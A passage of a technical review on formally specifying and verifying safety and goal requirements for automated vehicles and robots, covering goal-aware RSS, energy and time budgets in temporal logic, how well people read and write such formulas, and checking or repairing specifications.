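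A car can keep every required distance and still never reach its destination. *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic* (Hasuo, Eberhart et al., 2022) extends RSS so that its rules guarantee arrival as well as collision avoidance. Its main scenario is an emergency stop on a road with two traffic lanes and a shoulder. The car starts in the lane farthest from the shoulder and must stop at a set point on the shoulder. One other car is ahead of it, and two more are in the lane it must cross.

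The original rule keeps the car a safe distance from other cars but includes no plan for changing lanes. A car alongside in the middle lane may block its way until the first car has passed its stopping point. The National Institute of Informatics' *A New Method for Mathematically Proving the Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles* (2022) attributes this failure to short-sighted collision avoidance.

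Goal-aware RSS works backwards from the stop. To stop at the right place, the car must be on the shoulder with enough room to brake, which is 24.5 m if it brakes at 4 m/s² from 14 m/s. Reaching the shoulder with that much room becomes the goal of the previous manoeuvre, the move from the middle lane. That manoeuvre has its own starting condition, which becomes the goal of the one before it, and so on back to the present. The method does this separately for merging ahead of the neighbouring car and merging behind it. The result is a list of conditions on the current positions and speeds, each paired with a complete sequence of manoeuvres. While at least one condition is true, the car has a plan that gets it to the shoulder safely.

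The proofs use statements of the form {P} α {Q} : S, which mean that if P is true at the start, the manoeuvre α finishes, Q is true at the end, and S is true throughout. Here Q is "stopped at the set point on the shoulder" and S is "at least the RSS distance from every car ahead", so the statement is a reach-avoid requirement. To prove that α finishes, *Formal Verification of Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) looks for a positive quantity that falls at or above some constant rate, as a car's speed does under steady braking. The minimum rate is needed because, in continuous motion, a quantity that merely keeps falling might level off before reaching zero.

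*Proving Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles* (Hasuo, 2023) compares three versions of a simulated car. In one scenario, the version with no safety rule cut in dangerously. The version with the original RSS rule drove safely but never reached the shoulder, while the version with the goal-aware rule braked, merged behind the other car and stopped on the shoulder. In a second scenario, all three arrived safely, and the goal-aware version was faster because it accelerated and merged in front, so a proof of safety need not make a car slower.

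The proof of arrival assumes that the other cars keep a constant speed. In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023) add a fallback: if another car changes speed, the automated car follows the original distance rule, without any guarantee of arrival, and returns to a goal-aware plan when one is safe again. They tested this in simulation with a prototype planner from Mazda, varying the stopping point, the starting positions and speeds, and whether the other cars braked. There were no collisions, and the automated car reached the shoulder in every setting where the others did not brake.

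They also describe two runs in which the leading car in the middle lane did brake. In both, the autonomous car started at 14 m/s and the others at 10 m/s. In the first, the stopping point was 180 m away, and the autonomous car was accelerating to merge ahead of its neighbour when the leading car braked. The autonomous car braked too, then resumed the same plan and reached the stopping point. In the second, the stopping point was only 120 m away and the leading car braked for longer. Passing the neighbour was no longer safe, so the autonomous car merged behind it and still reached the stopping point. These two selected runs show that the car can recover, but they don't show how often it does.

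Each type of scenario needs its own rule and proof, and the National Institute of Informatics estimates that a complex scenario takes a few weeks' work. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) applies the method to intersections. *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues, 2026) automatically checks manoeuvres, such as overtaking, on a coarse grid. It suggests that logics like the one behind goal-aware RSS could then verify that a controller carries out the resulting plans safely.

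### Guessed limits, wide gaps and other drivers

One objection to RSS is that its braking limits are guesses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the rear car cannot determine how hard the front car can brake. Assuming a very high limit covers more cases, but in the extreme the rear car must treat every car ahead as parked, and traffic cannot flow normally. They want regulators to set the limits, with different values for robotic cars and for wet or icy roads. Everyone would then use the same assumptions, but the front car could still brake harder than assumed.

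In the worked example, much of the protection against underestimating the front car's braking comes from the rear car's ability to brake harder than assumed. Suppose the rear car keeps the 40.4 m gap and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. The rear car can stop in time by braking at about 4.4 m/s² instead of 4. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, the rear car needs to brake at about 7.3 m/s², which may not be possible on a wet road. Hasuo's 2022 introduction to RSS deliberately excludes such events, giving the example of a car hit by a comet.

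Others object that the gaps are too wide. Wang, Li and Sifakis (2020), in *Safe and efficient collision avoidance control for autonomous vehicles*, cite research showing that simply applying the RSS requirements makes traffic less efficient. They also cite a refinement that takes account of whether the rear car is accelerating or braking, which can narrow the gap. (In the example, a car that does not accelerate while reacting needs 35 m.)

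Their own controller speeds up only when it will still be able to stop within the free distance ahead. They proved it safe for obstacles that are stationary or moving in the same direction, and tested it in the Carla driving simulator. The controller doesn't rely on an assumption about the front car's brakes, but it also doesn't count the distance the front car covers while stopping. At 20 m/s with braking of 4 m/s², it requires 50 m even with no reaction time, which is more than RSS requires with a reaction time included.

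*Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) provides more direct evidence of overcaution by comparing an RSS safeguard with one that adapts to the car's driving policy. Over about 7,200 km of simulated driving with each, hard braking fell from 666 instances under RSS to 420 under the adaptive safeguard, and average speed rose from 56.2 to 59.3 km/h. Collisions fell from 61 to 54, which could be chance. The braking figures suggest that the RSS safeguard often intervened when it didn't need to. The collisions do not contradict the RSS proof, which covers only traffic that stays within its assumptions.

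*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) says it is unrealistic to expect every driver to follow the RSS rules at all times. Hasuo agrees in his introduction that accidents will still happen, but says the rules then help to identify who was responsible. This helps courts and insurers but does not protect the passengers. Another RSS rule gives passengers some protection by requiring a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. Testers still need a separate collision requirement, because a car can respond properly and be hit anyway.

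Reaching the goal depends on other drivers even more than avoiding a collision does. The distance rule allows for the car in front braking at any moment, up to the braking limit, but the guarantee of reaching the shoulder holds only until another car changes speed.

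## How are limits on energy and on time in unsafe states written?

A computer can check a braking distance from the vehicle's speed and position at one instant, but an energy budget depends on everything the vehicle has done so far. The cart uses up to 6 units in a single move. Under a rule that no move may use more than 5, the cart would fail even though it finishes within its budget of 25, while a cart that made six 5-unit moves would pass despite using 30. Time in the restricted zone must also be added up, because no single instant there is a breach. A basic STL statement such as o ≥ 0.5 covers only one instant, so it cannot express either limit on its own.

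### Keeping the total in the state

One solution is to make the total part of the state. Let b be the energy left in the budget and c(s, a) the cost of action a in state s. The counter b starts at 25 and falls with each move:

b₀ = 25, bₜ₊₁ = bₜ − c(sₜ, aₜ)

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy left, b (units) | 25 | 21 | 17 | 11 | 6 | 2 |

"Never exceed the budget" is now written □[0,5] (b ≥ 0), a safety requirement with the same form as the obstacle rule. Its robustness is 2, the lowest value in the table.

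If no cost is negative, b can never rise, so it is enough to check its last value. If there is a charger on the route, b can rise again, so every value must be checked. For example, a cart that starts with 25 units, spends 26 and then takes on 10 finishes with 9 in the calculation, but b fell to −1 along the way, so a real cart would have stopped before reaching the charger.

The controller, like the checker, needs access to the counter. *SCPO* (2023) gives an example with runs of ten steps and a limit of 5 on the total cost. After five steps the controller has used up its budget and must switch to a different action. A fixed rule is enough to make this switch if the state includes the running total, but otherwise the controller has to guess when to switch. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) argues more generally that, for a limit that must hold with probability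 1, the remaining budget is the only extra memory a controller needs. The size of the budget then only sets the counter's starting value, so in the experiments of *Sauté RL* (2022) a controller trained with some budgets could also work with others.

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) reviews research that uses counters for several kinds of limit, including limits that must hold at every step with probability 1. McMahan and Zhu (2024) developed planning algorithms for these every-step limits using a cost counter, but also proved that planning under them can be computationally hard.

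### Batteries that recharge

*Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes* (Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues, 2020) adds a battery to the MDP. The battery has a fixed capacity, each action consumes a set amount of energy in each state, and the vehicle recharges to full capacity in designated reload states. Older "energy" models let each step add or subtract any whole number of units. The consumption model is less flexible, but it suits a vehicle that always charges until full, and it is easier to solve. Blahoudek and colleagues proved that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether some controller never runs out of energy and, with probability 1, keeps returning to a target. At the time, a fast general algorithm for energy models would have required a theoretical breakthrough.

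In the worked example, the battery holds up to 20 units. The vehicle can shuttle between its starting point and a charger for 3 units per round trip, and it needs only 2 units to begin. If it does only this, it never runs out of energy but never reaches the target, much like the cart that stays parked. If it always heads for the target, it can run out whatever its starting charge. A working controller tries for the target when the battery holds at least 10 units and goes to the charger otherwise. The right action therefore depends on the vehicle's charge as well as its location.

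The obvious way to solve such a model is to copy every state for every battery level. A capacity of one million units then requires about a million copies of each state, although the capacity takes only 20 binary digits to write. Blahoudek and colleagues avoid the copies by computing the lowest sufficient charge for each state. They store the controller as ranges of charge with one action per range, such as trying for the target when the charge is 10 or more.

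*Resource-Constrained Robotic Planning in the face of Mixed Uncertainty* (Yin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a vehicle that carries goods between warehouses. A move succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise, the vehicle ends up at the warehouse numbered one lower. A human operator may also redirect the vehicle, but the model assigns no probability to this.

Yin and colleagues record the vehicle's charge in the state and disable any move that needs more charge than remains. Suppose the vehicle is at warehouse 2 with 5 units of charge and sets off for warehouse 7, which uses 2 units. It reaches warehouse 7 if the move works and warehouse 6 if the move falls short, but in either case the operator may divert it to warehouse 5. Warehouse 7 has a charger that fills the battery on arrival, while the other two leave the vehicle with 3 units, so the possible resulting states are (7,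 full), (5, 3) and (6, 3).

The controller then picks the move with the best worst case. Suppose the chance of eventually delivering the goods is 0.9 from (7, full), 0.6 from (5, 3) and 0.4 from (6, 3). The operator does the most harm by diverting the vehicle to 5 if the move works and leaving it at 6 if the move falls short. The move's worst-case chance of delivery is therefore 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56.

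The experiments use several vehicles at once, in networks of 4 to 16 warehouses. In the smallest network, recording the charge raised the number of states from 26 to 286, and recording progress through the task raised it to 858. A laptop took about half a second to find the best controller, which delivers with probability 0.883 even under the most harmful interference. Removing the states and moves that the battery cannot support before making the copies cut the 858 states to 275 and left the answer unchanged. At 16 warehouses, this pruning still cut the states from 15,906 to 6,618, but computing time fell only from 247 to 193 seconds. The guaranteed chance of delivery in that network was 0.811. The experiments did not compare these vehicles with ones that have unlimited energy, so the results do not show how much of the shortfall comes from the battery and how much from the operator.

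Yin and colleagues' definition of never running out has a gap because their vehicle may stop for good at any point. A vehicle that stops in an aisle with 1 unit of energy left, too little for any move, still counts as never having run out because it has never exceeded its capacity. Blahoudek and colleagues' model excludes this case. Its runs go on forever and every loop uses energy, so a controller that never runs out must always be able to get back to a charger. This definition is more useful for a robotaxi in a traffic lane.

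Both models require the battery to last in every run that can occur. A limit on average energy use is much weaker. For example, a cart with a 25-unit battery that needs 15 units in half of its runs and 35 in the other half meets an average limit of 25, but its battery dies in half of its runs. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Shortest Path with Energy Constraints in POMDPs*, call the limit on the average "soft" and the limit on every run "hard". They argue that a battery needs a hard limit, since a robot without charge can take no further actions. A soft limit would suit the warehouse's electricity bill, where cheap runs offset expensive ones.

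### Counting time in the formula

*Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* puts the total in the formula instead of the state. It adds one operator to STL, C^τ[a,b] φ, which means that φ holds for at least τ time units between a and b. Signals are evenly sampled, so with one sample per time unit the operator is true at time t when:

(number of samples from t + a to t + b at which φ is true) ≥ τ

Let z be 1 when the cart is in the restricted zone and 0 when it is not. Its six samples are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. Suppose that "should not linger" means at most three samples in the zone. The operator only sets minimums, so the author has to turn the limit around and require at least three samples outside the zone:

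C³[0,5] (z = 0)

The cart passes with no margin. After four seconds it had only two samples outside the zone, and a monitor could not have determined whether it passed until the last sample.

The cart's three samples in the zone could represent anywhere from 1 second to almost 5 seconds there, assuming it stayed in the zone from the 1-second mark to the 2-second mark and made no visits that fell entirely between samples. Confusing samples with elapsed time also makes it easy to set the wrong required count, as the paper's main example shows. An electricity standard, IEEE 1547, allows the voltage to exceed 1.7 times its nominal peak for at most 1.6 milliseconds in any minute. At one sample every 0.1 milliseconds, that is 16 samples. The paper's formula requires at least 600,000 − 16 samples below the voltage limit in the window [0, 600000], but this window has 600,001 samples when both ends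 count, so the formula allows 17 above it. The extra sample hardly matters in a minute of data, but for the cart, the same mistake would give C²[0,5], which allows four samples in the zone instead of three.

The operator's robustness is also defined, as the τ-th largest robustness of φ in the window. For example, a cart may be required to stay at least 1 m from the obstacle in at least four of its six samples. If its margins, from largest to smallest, are 1.4, 1.0, 0.6, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.3 m, the robustness is the fourth value, 0.2, and the cart passes. If five samples were required, the robustness would be −0.1. Requiring all six gives the minimum, which is the "always" of ordinary STL, and requiring one gives the maximum, which is "eventually". The new operator also allows the numbers in between. Because the robustness is still a single sample's margin in metres, it does not measure how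 long a cart exceeded its allowed time near the obstacle.

### How new is the operator?

*Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* makes two claims that are too strong: that STL cannot express limits on accumulated time, and that no other temporal logic known to its authors can either.

STL can express "φ holds in at least 15 of 20 samples", but the formula is long. There are 15,504 ways to choose 15 samples from 20. The formula has one alternative for each, requiring φ at all 15 chosen samples, and joins the alternatives with "or". This is legal STL because a window such as [3,3] picks out a single sample. The cart's limit needs only 20 alternatives. The paper supports its claim with two signals, one positive for 10 time units and the other for 15, and says no STL formula can tell them apart, but a long formula of this kind does.

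For evenly sampled signals and bounded windows, then, the gain seems to be shorter formulas. *Counting CTL* (2012) found something similar for a logic about branching futures: several counting operators did not let the logic express anything new, but they made some formulas exponentially shorter. Shorter formulas help human readers, because nobody can proofread 15,504 alternatives. Length matters less for computation, because a computer can store repeated parts once. The condition "at least k of the samples from number i onwards" has at most 300 versions here, and working through them amounts to keeping a counter.

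The result changes if events can happen at any moment, because any number of them may then fall inside a window and no fixed list of alternatives covers every case. Madnani, Krishna and Pandya (2015), in *Metric Temporal Logic with Counting*, studied an operator for "φ holds at least n times in this interval", which is almost the same as the 2025 one. They proved that metric temporal logic, the parent of STL, cannot express even "exactly two events within the next time unit" in this setting. Ho and Madnani (2024), in *When Do You Start Counting?*, attribute to Amir Pnueli the observation that such logics cannot count. Madnani, Krishna and Pandya also found a way to avoid the operator when checking whether any run could satisfy a formula. They use the same idea as the counter in the cart's state, labelling each event with a running count that restarts after n, and an ordinary formula then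 checks the labels.

The paper's review of earlier research acknowledges that *Signal Convolution Logic* (2018), designed for requirements such as "true for at least 95% of operating time", can express accumulated time. Duration calculus, a much older logic, can also express it. *Experiences from the European ProCoS Projects* (Bowen, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Zhou Chaochen, Tony Hoare and Anders Ravn conceived duration calculus at a project meeting in December 1990, after a colleague's talk on spikes in switching circuits.

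Duration calculus treats a condition as a function of time that is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not. The integral of this function over an interval is the accumulated time. Its standard example, which Hansen and Zhou, in *Duration Calculus*, use throughout their introduction, is a gas burner that leaks briefly whenever gas flows without a flame. Ventilation copes with the leaks if they take up no more than a twentieth of any interval lasting at least a minute. For an interval from b to e, in seconds:

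if e − b ≥ 60, then 20 · ∫ Leak(t) dt ≤ e − b

The one-minute minimum is essential, because without it the burner would break the rule the instant a leak began.

The burner's designers cannot control this integral directly, so they adopt two simpler rules: no leak lasts more than 1 second, and at least 30 seconds pass between leaks. These rules imply the requirement. If n leaks touch an interval of length L, the n − 1 gaps between them lie inside it, so 30(n − 1) ≤ L. The total leak time is at most n seconds, so it is at most L/30 + 1 seconds. This bound is no more than L/20 exactly when L is at least 60 seconds.

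So formal notation for accumulated time existed more than thirty years before the 2025 paper. *A Survey on Temporal Logics* (2010) also describes software that checks such formulas. The 2025 paper makes a more modest but still useful contribution. It offers counting in the notation that STL users already know, together with "until", a robustness value and an algorithm for monitoring a run in progress.

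### Four meanings of "at most 25 unsafe steps"

Defining the count precisely does not determine which runs the limit applies to. Consider two controllers whose runs each last 1,000 steps. The steady controller spends 25 steps in unsafe states in every run. The erratic controller spends 500 steps in unsafe states in one run out of twenty and none in the rest. Both average 25 unsafe steps per run. Let N be the number of unsafe steps in a run.

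| Meaning of the limit | Requirement | Steady controller | Erratic controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | The mean of N is at most 25 | Passes (25) | Passes (25) |
| Chance of exceeding | N exceeds 25 in at most 1% of runs | Passes (0%) | Fails (5%) |
| Every run | N is never more than 25 | Passes | Fails (500) |
| Longest unbroken stretch | Never more than 25 unsafe steps in a row | Passes | Depends on how the 500 steps are spread |

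A constrained MDP limits the average, and researchers commonly use this form when they train controllers under a cost limit. It works well when every unsafe step does the same small amount of harm and the harm adds up across a fleet, because the expected total over 1,000 runs is 25,000 unsafe steps for either controller. It is the wrong choice if a vehicle can survive 25 steps in a hot area but not 500.

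A limit on the probability of exceeding 25 unsafe steps separates the controllers if the designer tolerates a probability of less than 5%. It doesn't measure how far a run exceeds 25, so a run with 26 unsafe steps counts the same as a run with 500. Conditional value-at-risk includes the size of the excess by averaging unsafe steps over only the worst runs. Over the worst tenth of runs, the steady controller averages 25 unsafe steps and the erratic one averages 250.

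The strictest way to limit the total is to require every run to stay within the limit, and an energy counter enforces a limit of this kind. If every journey carries even a tiny chance of a long delay in the zone, only a parked vehicle can meet such a limit.

These meanings also require different evidence. One run with 26 unsafe steps shows that a controller breaks a limit of 25 for every run, but no single run can show that it breaks a limit on the average or on the chance of exceeding 25. Even twenty test runs may not be enough. The erratic controller has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of having no bad run among them, in which case the tester would measure an average of zero and rate it above the steady controller.

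Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure based on the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps. They compare two simulated paths with similar total costs, one with up to 8 unsafe steps in a row and the other with up to 3. They consider the longer stretch more harmful, and less useful for learning because the other path stays near the boundary that the controller needs to find. Their measure divides the longest stretch in each run by the length of the run, takes the highest result in each batch, and averages these over the batches during training. They designed it to compare how safely algorithms explore while they learn, but a limit on the longest stretch can also serve as a requirement on a finished controller.

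Plain STL can limit consecutive time in an unsafe zone with a short formula. For the cart, "never more than two samples in a row in the zone" is □[0,3] ◇[0,2] (z = 0), which requires at least one of any three consecutive samples to be outside the zone. The cart passes because its longest stretch in the zone is two samples.

Whether the total or the longest stretch matters more depends on the harm. A radiation dose builds up however the vehicle spreads out its visits, while an overheated motor can cool down between them. The two measures can also rank controllers in opposite orders. If the erratic controller's 500 unsafe steps alternate with safe ones, its longest stretch is 1 step, while the steady controller's is 25 if its unsafe steps are consecutive. A controller can get around a limit on the longest stretch alone by leaving the zone for one step and going straight back in. Requiring a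 minimum gap between visits, like the gas burner's 30 seconds between leaks, prevents this.

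## Does the formula say what its author meant?

A formula can be precise and still require the wrong thing. One example is the voltage formula that allows 17 samples above the limit instead of 16. A computer will check it exactly as written, and the results won't reveal the mistake. The aircraft proof that Sogokon and colleagues describe has the same weakness, because it is useful only if its formulas mean the same as the rules they came from. Software alone cannot confirm this, because only a person knows the intended meaning.

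### Three wrong formulas for the cart

Suppose the cart shares the floor with people and must slow to 0.5 m/s or less whenever someone is within 2 m. With p for the distance to the nearest person and v for the cart's speed, a natural formula for a one-minute run is:

□[0,60] (p ≤ 2 → v ≤ 0.5)

*STeP* (2026), which uses STL to generate robot actions, spells out that "if A then B" is short for "not A, or B". The rule is therefore true whenever nobody is within 2 m, whatever the cart's speed. If the simulated warehouse keeps everyone at least 10 m away, every run passes. Logicians call such a rule vacuously true. Robustness makes the problem worse, because "or" takes the larger of two margins. With nobody nearer than 10 m, the score is at least 8, far above the 0.1 the cart scored in its recorded run. These runs look very safe but give no evidence that the cart slows down for anyone.

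Swapping two operators is harder to notice. Suppose the cart should reach the loading point and stay there. The right formula is ◇□ (g ≤ 0.3), or "eventually always". The reverse, □◇ (g ≤ 0.3) or "always eventually", requires only that the cart keep coming back, so a cart that shuttles in and out forever would pass. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, asked students for a formula describing a light that turns off and stays off. Four of the answers were "always eventually off".

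A recorded run cannot expose this error if the formulas have no time windows. When the checker stops at the last instant of the record, "eventually always" and "always eventually" are both true exactly when the cart is at the loading point at that instant, so they always agree. With time windows, they can differ. ◇[0,50] □[0,10] (g ≤ 0.3) requires one unbroken ten-second stay starting within the first 50 seconds, while □[0,50] ◇[0,10] (g ≤ 0.3) requires a visit in every ten-second stretch starting in that period. A cart that first arrives 40 seconds into the run and stays parked satisfies the first formula and violates the second.

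Windows also cause errors of their own. Suppose the cart waits four seconds for a door, so that everything in its record happens four seconds later. An engineer extends the arrival deadline but forgets the other window:

□[0,5] (o ≥ 0.5) ∧ ◇[0,10] (g ≤ 0.3)

The cart is now closest to the obstacle at 6 seconds, one second after the obstacle window ends. It could hit the obstacle then and still pass the check. The obstacle part of the score rises from 0.2 to 0.7. A window that starts too late can also miss a collision. In Zeng, Zhang and colleagues' *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), an "always" formula whose window lies entirely after the end of the simulation is true, with infinite robustness.

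### How well people read formulas

Researchers often recommend formal specifications partly because people can read them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, examined 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic, found that none had tested it on anyone but the papers' authors, and then ran their own test.

The 62 participants were volunteers from the general public and from research groups in formal methods, the field that includes temporal logic. Thirteen counted as familiar with the field. Each participant judged 30 cases of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, in which the blue team had to bring a flag home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. Each case showed the starting positions and an STL specification for the blue team's moves, and the participant had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win. The possible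 answers were that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed a losing plan.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the cases in the pool were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants usually recognised valid specifications, but when a specification allowed the blue team to lose, they wrongly accepted it more often than not, which is the more dangerous error. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it.

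Participants more familiar with formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and they were equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Scores did not differ detectably between cases that showed the raw formula, an indented English version or a decision tree, though participants preferred the English. However, *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) reports that a format that splits a task into levels raised accuracy and cut response times in a study of 25 people with technical backgrounds. That study excluded responses with low accuracy on its objective questions, so it reveals little about readers who struggle with the logic.

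Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve people's judgement by making them work through examples. Their 55 participants judged specifications for a similar game, this time answering only "valid" or "invalid". One group simply answered. The others first had to draw runs that satisfied the specification, either three winning runs before calling it valid or one losing run before calling it invalid. For one of these groups, software also rejected any drawing that broke the specification.

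Accuracy was 62% without drawing, 66% with it and 67% with drawing and software feedback. These differences could be due to chance, but with about 15 people per group, the study could also have missed a modest benefit. Drawing roughly doubled the time people took. Drawing may not have helped because three winning runs do not rule out a losing one. People who wrongly approved an invalid specification were more likely to have drawn runs that did satisfy it. One participant had a better method, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and checking whether the specification would stop it.

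Writing formulas is harder than reading them. In *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), researchers who already knew linear temporal logic got 15% of their answers wrong when translating formulas into English and 28% wrong when translating English into formulas. The most common writing error was leaving out an "always". Without "always", the cart's constraint o ≥ 0.5 applies only to the first instant, when the cart is still 2 m from the obstacle.

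*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* found the same order of difficulty in other groups. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

| Group | Judging whether a run satisfies a formula | Describing a formula in English | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers at a specialist symposium | 8 | 20 | 34 |
| Students on a course that uses the logic (2024) | 3 | 16 | 25 |
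| Students after one lecture on the logic | 20 | 39 | 63 |

The groups did not all answer the same questions, and some of the researchers were in a hurry, so the rows are not a fair comparison of the groups. But in every row, judging a run was much easier than writing a formula.

### Letting a language model write the formula

Language models can now draft the formula from an ordinary sentence. Zeng and colleagues list NL2TL and, for traffic rules, TR2MTL as examples, and they use a model to draft STL for dangerous driving scenarios. Each part of their formula must state which vehicle it may change and which vehicles it may take into account. A program called a type checker tests the draft against these rules and returns any errors to the model for repair. The whole process produced at least one valid scenario from descriptions of 11 of 16 crash types, so this figure doesn't measure the translation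 alone. A type checker catches malformed formulas, but it would accept "always eventually" in place of "eventually always" because both are well formed.

*Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026), a talk, asks why people should not simply let language models write the formulas. It shows a typical mistake using two candidate formulas for the sentence "The red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first." The first formula requires the light to be on at the start and eventually to go off for good. This is wrong because the light need not be on at the start, and because the formula also allows it to flash any number of times in between. The second, correct formula keeps the light off except for one instant, which can come at any time. Both look plausible to someone who doesn't know the logic.

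Sometimes the English requirement is itself ambiguous. Prasad and colleagues contrast a robot that won't leave the dock until its battery is full with a robot whose motor is on until it reaches its destination. Most readers would expect the motor to stop on arrival, but the standard "until" operator lets it keep running. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) addresses ambiguity in grammar. If the cart must "avoid the zone and wait at the charger until the battery is full", it is unclear whether it may enter the zone afterwards. A translator that picks one reading without flagging the ambiguity may produce a valid formula that doesn't match what the author meant.

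A draft can also be too strict. *VernaCopter* (2024), a robot planner that first turns instructions into STL, was more consistent than a planner that worked directly from the instructions. But the prototype could be overcautious, and its specifications could be impossible to satisfy.

### Checking a formula with examples

Since people judge runs better than they write formulas, software can show them runs. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that generates an example signal satisfying the user's formula. If the example doesn't match what the user meant, they revise the formula and try again. The tool's developers found it useful for their own formulas about dangerous traffic situations. However, an example can happen to look right even when the formula is wrong, as the winning plans did in the capture-the-flag study.

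A more reliable method is to choose examples on which the candidate formulas give different results. For "reach the loading point and stay there", software can compare the two windowed formulas above and generate the run in which the cart arrives after 40 seconds and parks. It can then ask the user whether that run is acceptable, without showing them either formula. A "yes" rules out the "always eventually" formula.

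PICK, a tool by Prasad and colleagues, does this with several candidates at once. If the user's answers eliminate every candidate, it reports a problem instead of returning the least bad formula. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, the paper on PICK, argues that the process can also show users where their request was unclear. In a user study, people with essentially no knowledge of linear temporal logic started with three to nine candidates. The median number of runs they had to classify ranged from 8 to 13, depending on the task.

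*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) generates the candidate formulas automatically, sometimes millions of them. In one example, a delivery robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. The software compares this rule with a looser one that only requires a delivery at some point after each pickup. It shows the user a run with two pickups in a row and then one delivery, and the user rejects the run, which rules out the looser formula. In tests with 36 target formulas, the method found every target when it compared all the candidates. When any sequence of events was possible, it needed an average of 6.2 answers beyond the first ten labelled runs.

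But those answers came from a simulated user, and real users make mistakes. Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), who study a similar problem in computer programs, warn that labelled examples are often error-prone. In Roy and Huang's method, one wrong label permanently removes the correct formula. The method also cannot find a formula outside the set it searches.

Numeric thresholds are also hard to check. A run that passes the obstacle at 0.45 m violates a 0.5 m rule and satisfies a 0.4 m rule, but a user watching it may not know whether 0.45 m is safe.

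### Rules that never apply and rules that conflict

As a simple check on the rule about slowing near people, testers can count the instants at which someone was within 2 m of the cart. If the count is zero across all the tests, they need a new test in which someone steps into the aisle. A count above zero is only weak reassurance, because the person might have walked up to a cart that was already parked.

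Other checks need only the formulas and test whether any signal could satisfy a given one. *STLSat* (2026) describes how earlier research reduced checks for vacuous and redundant STL requirements to this test, and it adds a way to find which requirements in a set conflict. To test for redundancy, for example, the software looks for a signal that satisfies all the other requirements but violates the one being tested. If no such signal exists, the requirement is redundant.

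A check of this kind catches some human errors immediately. In the survey of finite and infinite runs, two people tried to write a formula for a light that alternates between on and off. Their formula required the light to be both on and off at the second instant, so no signal could satisfy it.

Two requirements can conflict and still pass a consistency check if the condition that triggers them never has to occur. Suppose one requirement makes a cart stop whenever it has fewer than 5 units of energy left, and another makes it drive to a charger at 0.3 m/s or more under the same condition. A cart that never falls below 5 units satisfies both. The check detects the conflict only when the author adds a requirement that the energy fall below 5 units at some point.

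The check also leaves out the layout of the warehouse unless someone writes it down. If the loading point is 0.1 m from the obstacle, a cart within 0.3 m of the loading point is at most 0.4 m from the obstacle, so it cannot satisfy the 0.5 m rule. Software that treats the two distances as unrelated signals will still find a solution. The formula whose obstacle window ended at 5 seconds passes all of these checks because it is consistent, it applies and neither half is redundant.

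### Repairing a requirement from recorded runs

When a vehicle breaks a requirement, the requirement may need to change. *Automated Repair of Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems in Simulink Requirements Tables* (Babikian, Di Sandro and colleagues, 2026) automates this change for requirements written in a notation that engineers use with the Simulink simulator. The software takes a set of recorded runs and a requirement that at least one run breaks, then searches for a version that every run satisfies. It assumes that engineers have already decided to change the requirement rather than the vehicle.

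In one example, a simulated car's engine must not exceed 4,650 rpm while the throttle and brake are within their stated ranges, but in one run it reaches about 4,765 rpm. One repair to the requirement raises the limit to 4,800 rpm. Another switches the rule off once the throttle has been above 96.3% for 2.56 seconds. The engine breaks the limit exactly then, so the second repair makes the rule vacuously true during the violation.

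The scoring method makes that kind of repair look like a small change. A rule of the form "if A then B" is scored by the larger of two margins, one for A being false and one for B being true. At the worst moment the throttle is at 96.31%, which is 3.69 points below the upper end of the range in which the rule applies. The violation therefore scores −3.69, although the engine is about 115 rpm over its limit.

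A repair has to do more than make every recorded run satisfy the requirement, since a limit of 46,500 rpm would also do that. Babikian and colleagues therefore favour repairs that stay close to the original, make sense and do not switch the rule off. They compared seven versions of their method on 12 requirements from six case studies and found that it could produce correct and useful repairs, where "correct" means only that all the recorded runs satisfy the new requirement. If every recorded cart passes the obstacle at 0.4 m, changing the limit from 0.5 m to 0.4 m is a correct and very small repair, but someone still has to find out why the limit was 0.5 m.

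## How do testers find violations in simulation, and what does a pass show?

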